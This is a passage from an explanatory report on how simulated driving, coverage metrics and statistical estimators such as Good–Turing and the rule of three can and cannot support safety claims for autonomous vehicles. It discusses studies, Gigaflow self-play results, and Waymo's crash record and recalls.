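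*PhysCov* (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023) classifies situations by what the ego vehicle can physically reach. The method combines the sensor readings with the vehicle's speed and dynamics, keeps only the part of the surroundings that could affect the vehicle, and reduces that part to a simple geometric shape. Different shapes count as different classes. A wall 60 metres ahead may matter at 100 km/h but not at 20 km/h, so the same street can belong to two classes. A list of road types would miss this difference. However, the shape alone does not distinguish a child from a postbox. According to *SCOUT* (2025), measures of this kind are also hard to transfer because they often depend on details of a particular simulator.

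### Does higher coverage find more faults?

The evidence is mixed. Hildebrandt and colleagues tested two vehicles in two simulators and found a high positive correlation between PhysCov and the number of crashes the tests revealed. Woodlief and colleagues found that S3C was better than existing methods at separating the classes of camera input that caused failures. *Towards Reliable AI* (2023) also reports a strong correlation between coverage and faults found. Its method places every test on a two-dimensional map of test features, calculates a boundary around all possible tests, and measures how much of the enclosed area the existing tests fill.

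As in the study of road shapes, correlations like these may partly reflect the size of the test sets. A stricter check is to choose tests by coverage and see whether they find more faults than randomly chosen tests.

Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, compared two ways of choosing test conditions at a T-junction in the CARLA simulator. One method chose conditions at random, while the other favoured those it had used least. They planted three faults in a car with camera-based emergency braking. The first raised the confidence threshold for treating an object as a vehicle from 0.70 to 0.80. The second made the car ignore vehicles near the edges of the image, and the third made it brake only when another vehicle was within 1.5 metres, instead of the usual 2.5.

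Random selection revealed more failures than the coverage-guided method. Proma and Alexander had expected the opposite, because they had made the faults milder than those in an earlier experiment and so harder to find by chance. The earlier experiment, in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), had a similar result, as did *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*. In those two studies, the guided method covered more of the possible situations in the same computing time but had no significant advantage in finding faults.

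One likely reason is that random selection also balances the conditions over time. If it picks every level of rain with equal probability, each level will be tested about equally often after a few hundred runs. In addition, the guided method balanced each condition separately, which does not guarantee that unusual combinations are tested. Balancing the rain also does not help find a fault that depends on the distance to another car.

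These were small experiments at a single junction, so they don't show that coverage is useless for long drives. They do suggest that a gap in coverage is a good reason to run another test, and that high coverage is weak evidence that few faults remain.

### The discovery curve and the unseen mass

A coverage percentage requires a known total, which a tester often lacks because new graphs keep appearing and people add classes to hand-made lists as they watch the drives. The tester can instead plot the number of classes met so far against the number of situations. This discovery curve rises steeply at first and flattens as new classes become rare. In the data from Schallau and colleagues, all 11 classes on one list had appeared after 12,233 situations. On another list, 41 of the 42 classes had appeared after about 59,400 situations, and the last class did not appear in the remaining 54,000.

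The slope at the end of the curve estimates the unseen mass, which is the probability that the next situation belongs to a class not yet met. Reading a slope off a bumpy curve is unreliable. The Good–Turing estimate, a method from 1953, uses the class counts instead:

unseen mass ≈ *f*₁/*n*

Here *n* is the number of situations and *f*₁ is the number of classes met exactly once. The formula works because a situation whose class was met only once would be new to the rest of the log if it were removed. The share of such situations is *f*₁/*n*.

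*Forking* (2026), a paper on language models, gives the exact relationship. If class *k* has probability *p*ₖ, the chance of missing it in *n* independent situations is (1 − *p*ₖ)ⁿ. The expected unseen mass is therefore

*U*ₙ = Σ *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)ⁿ

Among *n* + 1 situations, the expected number of classes met exactly once is (*n* + 1) Σ *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)ⁿ. Dividing this by *n* + 1 gives *U*ₙ. So *f*₁/*n* estimates the unseen mass one situation earlier, but the difference is negligible in a long log.

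Suppose the drives contain 20,000 situations and 60 classes that occurred once. The unseen mass is 60/20,000, or 0.3%. At ten situations per kilometre, the ego vehicle should meet a new class about every 33 kilometres. An approximate standard error is

√(*f*₁ + 2*f*₂ − *f*₁²/*n*)/*n*

where *f*₂ is the number of classes met twice. If *f*₂ is 20, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 0.4%, or one new class every 25 to 50 kilometres. The same counts give a rough lower limit on how many classes are still missing, *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), which is 90 here. So the remaining 0.3% probably consists of many rare classes.

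Some estimators are more accurate than Good–Turing. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, used a genetic algorithm to search for a formula suited to each sample. Their estimators had about 80% of the mean squared error of Good–Turing. The simpler Good–Turing estimator is usually good enough for deciding whether to keep driving.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea from classes never met to classes met too few times. By the same reasoning, the probability that the next situation belongs to a class met fewer than three times is about (*f*₁ + 2*f*₂ + 3*f*₃)/*n*. If 15 classes occurred three times, this is (60 + 40 + 45)/20,000, or about 0.7%.

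On seeded drives, the tester should leave the scripted events out of the count. The designer decides how often they occur, so including them would partly measure how much of the designer's list the drives had covered. The tester should also exclude drives in traffic that the simulator has made more dangerous.

### The coupon-collector calculation

The Good–Turing method estimates the total probability of the classes not yet seen. A tester may also want to know how long it would take to see every class, or one particular rare class. Statisticians call this the coupon-collector problem, after people who try to complete a set of picture cards bought at random.

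With *N* equally likely classes, meeting all of them takes on average

*N* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*)

situations. For 1,000 classes this is about 7,485. The first 900 take about 2,300 and the last 100 take about 5,200.

Real classes are far from equally likely, and the rarest one largely determines the total. For a class with probability *p*, the number of situations needed for a chance τ of meeting it at least once is about

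*S* = ln(1/(1 − τ))/*p*

If a class makes up one in a million situations, the drives need to include about 3 million situations for a 95% chance that it appears at least once. At ten situations per kilometre, that is 300,000 kilometres.

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, turned this into a method for deciding whether a collection of recorded traffic is complete. They start with the observed frequency of each known type of situation, add one hypothetical undiscovered type with a chosen probability, and reduce the other probabilities slightly so that the total is still 1. A computer then draws situations at random until every type has appeared, and repeats this thousands of times to find how many draws are enough in, for example, 99% of the trials. If the real collection contains more situations than that and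 no new type has appeared, collection can stop.

In one invented motorway example, 50,000 situations fell into 45 types. For an undiscovered type with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the method required 46,561 situations, so the collection was large enough. For a probability of 1 in 100,000, it required 512,982, so collection had to continue.

The short formula for *S* gives nearly the same answer in the first case (46,052) and a somewhat lower one in the second (460,517). It is also more relevant when some known types are very rare. In an invented city example, the undiscovered type had a probability of 1 in 1,000. The simulation required 46,007 situations for a 95% chance of completing the set, while the formula gives about 3,000. The extra situations were needed to find the rarest known types again, which the tester already knows exist.

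In the motorway example from Hauer and colleagues, the collection had a 99% chance of including any one type of situation as common as 1 in 10,000. They conclude that, with 99% probability, no undiscovered type that common exists. This is too strong, because if there were 50 such types, the chance of having found them all would be only about 60%.

### Where both estimates fail

Both methods assume that situations are independent, but situations within a drive are not, which is also the reason for the design effect. The runs by Schallau and colleagues are an extreme case. Their 1,104 hours of driving came from just over eight hours of simulated time seen from many vehicles. All the situations in a run had the same randomly chosen weather, so they drew the weather only 100 times, however many situations they counted.

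Correlation also distorts the Good–Turing estimate in a less obvious way. If a drive passes three sets of roadworks in fog and no other drive has any, the class has three appearances and does not count towards *f*₁, although only one drive found it. The estimate is then too low. Counting by drive corrects this:

new classes expected in the next drive ≈ classes found in only one drive ÷ number of drives

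Suppose the 20,000 situations came from 200 drives of 10 kilometres, and 90 classes appeared in only one drive. The next drive should then add an average of 0.45 new classes, or one every 22 kilometres instead of every 33.

Neither method can detect classes that the simulator cannot produce. Hauer and colleagues note a similar limit for recordings, since more data from flat country is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. Schallau and colleagues had to leave out roadworks and other temporary changes to the road because their simulation contained none. A discovery curve from such drives can become flat even though a whole category is missing. To look for these gaps, the tester can run the same classification on recordings from real roads and list the classes that never appear in simulation. This check cannot reveal classes that are also missing from the recordings.

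Meeting a class of situations once is also not enough to test it. *The Need for Dependency Coverage for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) points out that many different situations can occur within one covered scenario. A cut-in 40 metres ahead and one 5 metres ahead may both count as "cut-in, motorway, dry", but handling the first shows little about whether the ego vehicle can handle the second. Recording the range of gaps and speeds within each class shows how much of this variation the drives covered. Hauer and colleagues deliberately leave open how many tests each type needs.

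Labelling mistakes push the estimate in the other direction. If the program mislabels one situation in 1,000, a log of 20,000 contains 20 mistakes, and each could create a false class with a single member. In the example with 60 such classes, a third of them could be false. Sixty clips are few enough for a person to watch them all and find the mistakes.

### A rule for when to stop

A workable rule has to set its limits before the drives begin. The tester fixes the list of classes, runs the drives in batches of perhaps 50, and stops when the following conditions hold after two batches in a row:

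- The ego vehicle has met every required class at least 30 times, in at least ten different drives, and across the planned range of speeds and gaps.
- The expected number of new classes per drive is below the chosen limit, even at the upper end of its confidence interval.
- Somebody has watched every situation whose class appeared in only one drive, and corrected the labels or the list where necessary.

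Free-running drives alone will rarely meet the first condition, so seeded drives or single-event tests have to supply the rare classes. The second condition should use only the free-running drives. Requiring two successful batches in a row reduces the chance of stopping because of one lucky batch.

The numbers in the rule are a matter of judgement. Thirty independent encounters without a failure still allow a true failure rate of up to about 10% in that class, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300. Hauer and colleagues admit that a suitable probability for the undiscovered type is difficult to choose in advance. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, call for firmer statistical foundations for this kind of testing in general.

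The rule also treats all new classes alike. An unseen mass of 0.3% is harmless if it consists of unusual combinations of drizzle and parked vans, but serious if it includes vehicles driving the wrong way. The tester cannot tell which from the counts, although the most recently found classes give some indication. If several of those led to collisions, it makes sense to continue testing regardless of the estimate.

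A software update can also invalidate the coverage result. Hauer and colleagues give the example of a car that changes lanes into a gap between two others. A new version that keeps a larger safety distance may not attempt the manoeuvre, so the same drive would no longer include that class of situation. Coverage therefore applies only to the version tested, and the tester has to count again after each release.

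## What simulated distance can and cannot show about safety

Good coverage shows that the drives included the right kinds of situations. To claim that a car will rarely crash, a developer also needs enough simulated distance and a reason to believe that what happened in simulation would happen on the road.

### The rule of three

Suppose that crashes happen at random, at a steady rate of λ per kilometre. The chance of covering *n* kilometres without one is

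e^(−λ*n*)

If λ is high, a long run without a crash would be a surprising piece of luck. Statisticians usually set the limit at a 5% chance, which gives

λ = −ln(0.05)/*n* = 2.996/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the crash rate of about 3/*n* after *n* kilometres without a crash. A car that has driven 3 million kilometres without a crash could therefore still have a true rate of one per million kilometres. The same rule applies to encounters, so the failure rate could still be about 10% after 30 encounters without a failure. One crash during the test raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3.

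Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far automated cars would have to drive on public roads to prove themselves. They treated each mile as a separate trial with reliability *R*, the chance of getting through it without a failure. For a confidence level *C*, the number of failure-free miles needed is

*n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(*R*)

When failures are very rare, this formula gives the same answer as the rule of three. The American road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013, so at 95% confidence *n* is 2.996/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. The table applies their formulas to three human benchmarks and assumes a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

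| Human benchmark (United States) | Rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars | Miles to estimate the rate within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 65 days | 125 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 26 days | 51 million |

The distances in the last column are much longer because estimating a rate to that precision takes about 96 failures. For deaths, the fleet would need 400 years to drive the required distance.

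Even a car with half the human death rate would probably fail the 275-million-mile test, because it would have only a 22% chance of covering that distance without a death.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Lorenzo Strigini points out that the calculation assumes an unchanging system used in an unchanging way. A software update or a move to a new city breaks that assumption. According to another message in the thread, the assumption is normally wrong, but the calculation is still worth doing because it shows how overoptimistic a claim is even under the best possible conditions.

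### Why simulated kilometres do not replace road kilometres

Simulation seems to remove the obstacle of time. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, the system that learned to drive among copies of itself. One machine with eight graphics processors simulates 7.2 million kilometres of driving per hour, for less than $5 per million kilometres. At that rate it would cover 275 million miles in about two and a half days, for about $2,200 or less.

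But the rule of three would then give an upper bound on the crash rate in the simulator's world. The rate on the road also depends on how the two worlds differ:

λ_road = *g* × λ_sim + *u*

Here *g* corrects the rate of failures that the simulator can produce. If these failures are twice as frequent on the road as in the simulator, *g* is 2. The term *u* is the rate of failures that the simulator cannot produce, such as skidding on spilled oil when every simulated road has good grip. More simulated distance tightens the bound on λ_sim but does not reduce the uncertainty in *g* or *u*.

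Suppose a system drives 3 billion simulated kilometres without a crash, so λ_sim is at most one per billion kilometres. Other tests show *g* is at most 4.5, so the first term is at most 4.5 per billion. The company's cars have also driven 10 million kilometres on real roads without a crash. On that evidence alone, *u* could be as high as 300 per billion kilometres, for a total of 304.5. Doubling the simulated distance would reduce the total to about 302.

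The road kilometres alone give a bound of 300, so the simulation does not improve the bound in this example. Simulation can improve it only if the developer has separate evidence that *u* is small.

### Measuring the gap

One way to estimate *g* is to run the same tests on a track and in simulation. If a car fails 10 of 200 tests on the track and 6 of 200 in the simulator, the ratio is 1.7, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 4.5. The 4.5 used above is the upper end of this interval. Comparing braking distances, gaps and speeds gives more information per test than counting failures, and can show whether matching failure rates have different causes.

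For *u*, a developer can collect failures from real roads, including minor ones, and try to reproduce each in simulation. If *s* is the share that the simulator cannot reproduce, then

λ_road = *g* × λ_sim/(1 − *s*)

Suppose the simulator reproduces 57 of 60 failures. The missing share is 5%, with an interval from 1% to 14%. Using the upper limit of 14%, the bound on the road rate falls from 300 to about 5.2 per billion kilometres. (Strictly, three separate 95% limits guarantee only 85% confidence when combined.)

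This is a large improvement, so the 60 failures need close scrutiny. They must have occurred after the developer froze the simulator, since a simulator adjusted to reproduce particular failures will reproduce them. They must also resemble the failures that matter, because a simulator might reproduce nearly all clumsy lane changes but few of the events that kill people.

Published comparisons of simulated and real driving are encouraging but small. The matching rankings in the Xiaomi study support using a simulator to choose between software versions, but a simulator could rank versions perfectly and still make every one look ten times safer than it is. The crash rate of TeraSim's simulated human drivers closely matches Michigan's, but this is also weak evidence about *g* because the comparison doesn't cover the automated car.

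Researchers know more about what happens when a driving system moves from one simulator to another. Sisask and colleagues trained their systems on a simulated map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them in a real car. They traced many of the systems' failures in a second simulator, CARLA, to specific differences between the two simulators.

In the training simulator, the software set the steering angle directly, whereas CARLA's cars respond to steering in a more complicated way. The systems made no meaningful progress in CARLA until the team varied the strength of steering and acceleration by up to 10% during training, without giving the systems the exact amount.

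Traffic-light rules also differed between the training simulator and CARLA. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations by one of their two systems. In about 84% of them, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. The training simulator allowed this, but CARLA counts it as a violation if the car has not fully entered the junction. In the other 16%, the car drove round the red stop line through the oncoming lane, which the training simulator allowed because it drew the line only across the lane entering the junction. More driving in the training simulator would not have recorded this as a fault, because its rules permitted it.

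More training did not guarantee a safer system. On the Longest6 routes, a system trained on 630 years of simulated driving had 0.38 collisions with vehicles per kilometre, while one trained on 57 years had 0.10. The two had different network designs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of distance.

### The self-play study

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained Gigaflow for 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. The rule of three does not apply to this distance because the driver crashed many times and kept changing as it trained.

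The distance also came from a small set of roads. The eight maps contained 136 kilometres of road. The simulator stretched, skewed and mirrored the maps to make 128 versions. On average, simulated vehicles drove the equivalent of each original kilometre almost 12 million times. The system still learned from this repetition. In a test where several lanes had to merge into one, vehicles from the leftmost lane usually failed early in training and merged reliably only after about 90 million kilometres.

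The average of more than 3 million kilometres between incidents comes from a separate evaluation after training, in easier conditions. The researchers removed the random disturbances to vehicle movement, set every driver to prioritise safety and replaced the erratic traffic lights used in training with CARLA's normal ones. Each driver made 15 decisions per second instead of about three, and perceived its vehicle as slightly larger than it was, which left a safety margin. The average distance between incidents took 17.5 years of continuous driving, so the mean speed was only about 20 km/h.

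The paper compares this with one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for American drivers, and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in a study of San Francisco. These are a poor benchmark for Gigaflow, because human drivers have to see the road for themselves and share it with drunk or distracted people. Gigaflow received the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly from the simulator, and all of those road users ran the same careful software.

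The team also tested the trained system in three simulators without further training. The distances in the last column are upper limits for nuPlan and Waymax, whose recorded situations each cover less than 100 metres.

| Simulator | Gigaflow's score | Best earlier score | Collisions | Average distance between collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 | 0.08 per km with vehicles | 12.5 km |
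| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 | 15 in 1,118 situations | under 7.5 km |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 | 187 in 44,097 situations | under 24 km |

These are excellent scores. nuPlan and Waymax use real street maps and recorded traffic, none of which Gigaflow had trained on. Its training maps were variants of CARLA's, so in CARLA only the simulator and its traffic were new.

The distances between collisions are still more than 100,000 times shorter than in Gigaflow's own simulator. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute most of the collisions to the tests. In Waymax, by their count, other vehicles caused 55.6% of the collisions, and another 41.7% were already under way when the situation began. They judged that Gigaflow was at fault and could have avoided the crash in only five cases. Waymax also records a collision in 0.61% of the original human drives, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow, so many of the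 recorded collisions must be errors in the data.

But even the five at-fault collisions happened in less than 4,410 kilometres, or one per 882 kilometres at most, which is still about 3,400 times the rate of incidents in the self-play evaluation. Some of the difference may arise because the recorded situations include more difficult moments than ordinary driving. Either way, the 3 million kilometre figure applies only to this driver among copies of itself.

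Those copies did not drive quite like people. In a Waymo test of how realistic simulated road users are, Gigaflow scored 0.62, compared with 0.72 for recorded human driving and 0.66 for the best model in the comparison.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they worked entirely in simulation and largely left out perception. They say developers will need methods for transferring such systems to real cars before anyone can claim the systems work in the physical world.

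### Many kinds of rare event

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, argues that rare events limit what test driving can achieve, whatever the distance. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warns that developers who drive until something fails, fix it and drive on could fall short of acceptable safety if surprises have a heavy-tailed distribution. This means that there are a huge number of kinds of surprise, each very rare, that together make up much of the risk.

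Two hypothetical worlds show why the number of kinds of dangerous surprise matters. In both, a car meets a dangerous surprise once per million kilometres. The developer drives 100 million kilometres and permanently fixes every kind that turns up.

| | World with 50 kinds | World with 50,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs once per | 50 million km | 50 billion km |
| Surprises met during testing | about 100 | about 100 |
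| Kinds found and fixed | 43 | 100 |
| Surprises not yet fixed, once per | 7.4 million km | 1 million km |

The same work makes the car more than seven times safer in the first world and hardly any safer in the second. The developer could tell which world they were in by estimating the unseen mass, because in the second world nearly every surprise would be the first of its kind.

The developer would have to drive 100 billion kilometres to get the same improvement in the second world. Gigaflow's machine could simulate that distance in about 19 months for half a million dollars. The simulation would help only if it could produce all 50,000 kinds of surprise, and nobody would have thought to include most of them.

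Koopman adds in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that a surprising situation can consist entirely of familiar things. A person standing with one hand on a stop sign may be a pedestrian waiting to cross. If the pole isn't fixed to the ground, the person is probably a road worker, and the car must wait until the worker turns the sign round. A system may have encountered thousands of people, poles and stop signs without learning this distinction. Simulated traffic can produce new combinations of movements by itself, but someone has to add portable stop signs to the simulation.

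Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, even if it is common on the road. This definition is useful to engineers, but it makes part of the argument circular, because Koopman also says that every mistake by an automated car, apart from equipment defects, is by definition an edge case. A list of mistakes therefore cannot show whether rare events account for most of the risk. That requires measuring how often each situation occurs on the road and how much harm it causes.

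### Handling what the system has never met

Drivers can handle situations they have not met before. People usually slow down when they see something odd ahead. Koopman describes noticing a person beside the road and a dog in the middle of it, and slowing because something seemed wrong. The dog was straining on its hind legs against a leash too thin to see.

If *r*ₖ is how often surprise *k* occurs and *q*ₖ is the chance that the system fails the first time it meets it, the risk from unfamiliar events is

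*r*₁*q*₁ + *r*₂*q*₂ + *r*₃*q*₃ + …

The table above assumed that every new surprise was dangerous, so each *q*ₖ was 1. If general habits such as slowing down and keeping a distance work 99% of the time, the world with 50,000 kinds of surprise has one failure per 100 million kilometres before the developer has fixed any of them. The disagreement is therefore largely about how big *q* is.

Gigaflow provides some evidence that a system can handle conditions it did not meet in training. Red lights in its training lasted at most ten seconds, yet the system waited at much longer ones in other simulators. During training, up to 5% of the other drivers occasionally failed to see vehicles and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason, so the system had to learn to leave room for mistakes it could not predict. By contrast, the systems that Sisask and colleagues trained sometimes stopped halfway through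 tight turns, possibly because the Tartu map used in training had no similar turns.

A tester can measure *q* by keeping whole kinds of event out of training and development, then staging them. Fail2Drive did something similar with paired routes, and success rates fell on the unfamiliar versions. The rule of three applies here too, but to kinds of event instead of kilometres. A system that handles 300 different unfamiliar kinds without a failure has a *q* of at most about 1%. Repeating one kind 300 times would provide little evidence about the other 299. The result also applies only to surprises like those the testers could imagine. This is a serious limitation because nobody can randomly sample events that nobody has thought of.

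Koopman's remedy is for the car to detect when it cannot make sense of a situation and request human help. Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants for this purpose. The car must request help in time, and the assistant must understand the scene, have the time and controls to resolve it, and make no mistakes. A long simulated drive that includes just the driving software tests only the request for help. If the simulator resolves each request instantly and correctly, the results will be better than a real service could achieve.

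### Waymo's record on the road

Waymo has driven far enough to test both arguments against real crash data. It reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. Its cars were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 expected for human drivers.

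Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death, a reduction of 55 crashes. This implies about three crashes instead of the 58 expected at the human rate. With so few crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 85% to 99%, even if the human rate is exactly right.

These are a company's figures about its own cars, but independent work has found broadly similar results. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

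Waymo's record over 270 million miles counts against a strong version of the heavy-tail argument, in which unfamiliar events would keep automated cars more dangerous than human drivers. Over that distance, the cars must have encountered many things absent from their training data, and the injury figures already include any resulting harm. The cars also had remote assistants, so the record does not reflect the software's performance alone.

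The record is weaker evidence about the rarest and worst events. By the rule of three, a kind of crash that has never happened in 271 million miles could still have a true rate of 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is about the overall human death rate in the table above. Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their test also requires no deaths and an unchanging system. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, points out in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, an article in Fortune, that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly. Many of the miles therefore came from versions that may drive differently from today's.

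An earlier version of Waymo's safety page specifies that the human benchmarks are for surface streets. Waymo began offering freeway rides to passengers in California only in November 2025, and some of its best-known recent failures occurred on freeways.

### Recalls over roadworks, floods and school buses

In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall over how its cars behaved around school buses. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a bus with flashing red lights, then set off again before the lights were off or the stop arm had folded back, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

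NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the next recall, which involved cars on faster roads that might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. According to NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by April 20, 2026, but was still developing a permanent remedy. In the terms used to plan simulated drives, Waymo first shrank the operational design domain.

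The third recall covered 3,871 vehicles that might drive into closed freeway construction zones at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons. The software might fail to recognise the zone, or it might give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second reason is a conflict between two sensible aims, which tests of each aim alone could miss.

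The 13 incidents behind this recall happened on only three days, according to The Washington Times (2026). In the Phoenix area, Waymo cars entered construction zones once on April 11 and five times on April 19. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between lane-closure cones on May 18. Human drivers' mistakes are mostly independent of each other, but a fleet running the same software can repeat one mistake wherever the same conditions occur. The rule of three assumes independent failures, so a fleet's mileage can make it look safer than it is if most of the miles come from days without the difficult conditions.

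Waymo began installing a software fix on June 16, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), and began gradually restoring freeway rides in late July. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Sataua reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety", and that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

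Roadworks, floods and stopped school buses are familiar, but their details vary widely, and a closure marked by an unusual arrangement of cones and signs could be the kind of new combination Koopman means. The public descriptions are too brief to tell whether these failures came from rare details or from a general weakness. The failure at the November closure supports his warning that a fix may not work, although the software could have failed there for a different reason than in the spring.

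The injury statistics and the recalls are compatible, because a car can crash far less often than people overall and still handle one kind of situation worse than most people do. A crash rate averages over every situation the car meets. Driving into a closed freeway lane doesn't raise that rate unless the car hits something, even though the same mistake could have been fatal if a road crew had been working there.

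Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions tens of billions of simulated miles and argues that closed-loop simulation can reveal rare events before cars encounter them on the road. The recalls do not show whether Waymo's simulations failed, because recalls do not disclose which situations a company had simulated or the results. The engineers may have left these closures out, simulated them unrealistically, or seen the problem and misjudged its importance.

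### What regulators accept simulation for

The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, let manufacturers use simulation as part of their evidence. A manufacturer must first show that its simulation tools are credible for that purpose, partly by comparing their results with physical tests. Approval also involves tests of the real vehicle. Under the 2022 text, simulation can therefore cover more situations than physical testing alone, but a large total of simulated kilometres is not enough for approval. Later amendments may have changed these rules.

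California will keep its freeway restrictions on Waymo until the company can show that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Simulated drives could help show how the cars respond, by varying the position of traffic cones, the surrounding traffic and the car's speed thousands of times. Detection is harder to demonstrate this way. A simulator that gives the driving system the exact position of every cone cannot test detection at all. One that generates camera and lidar data can test it only if the system recognises real and simulated cones equally well.
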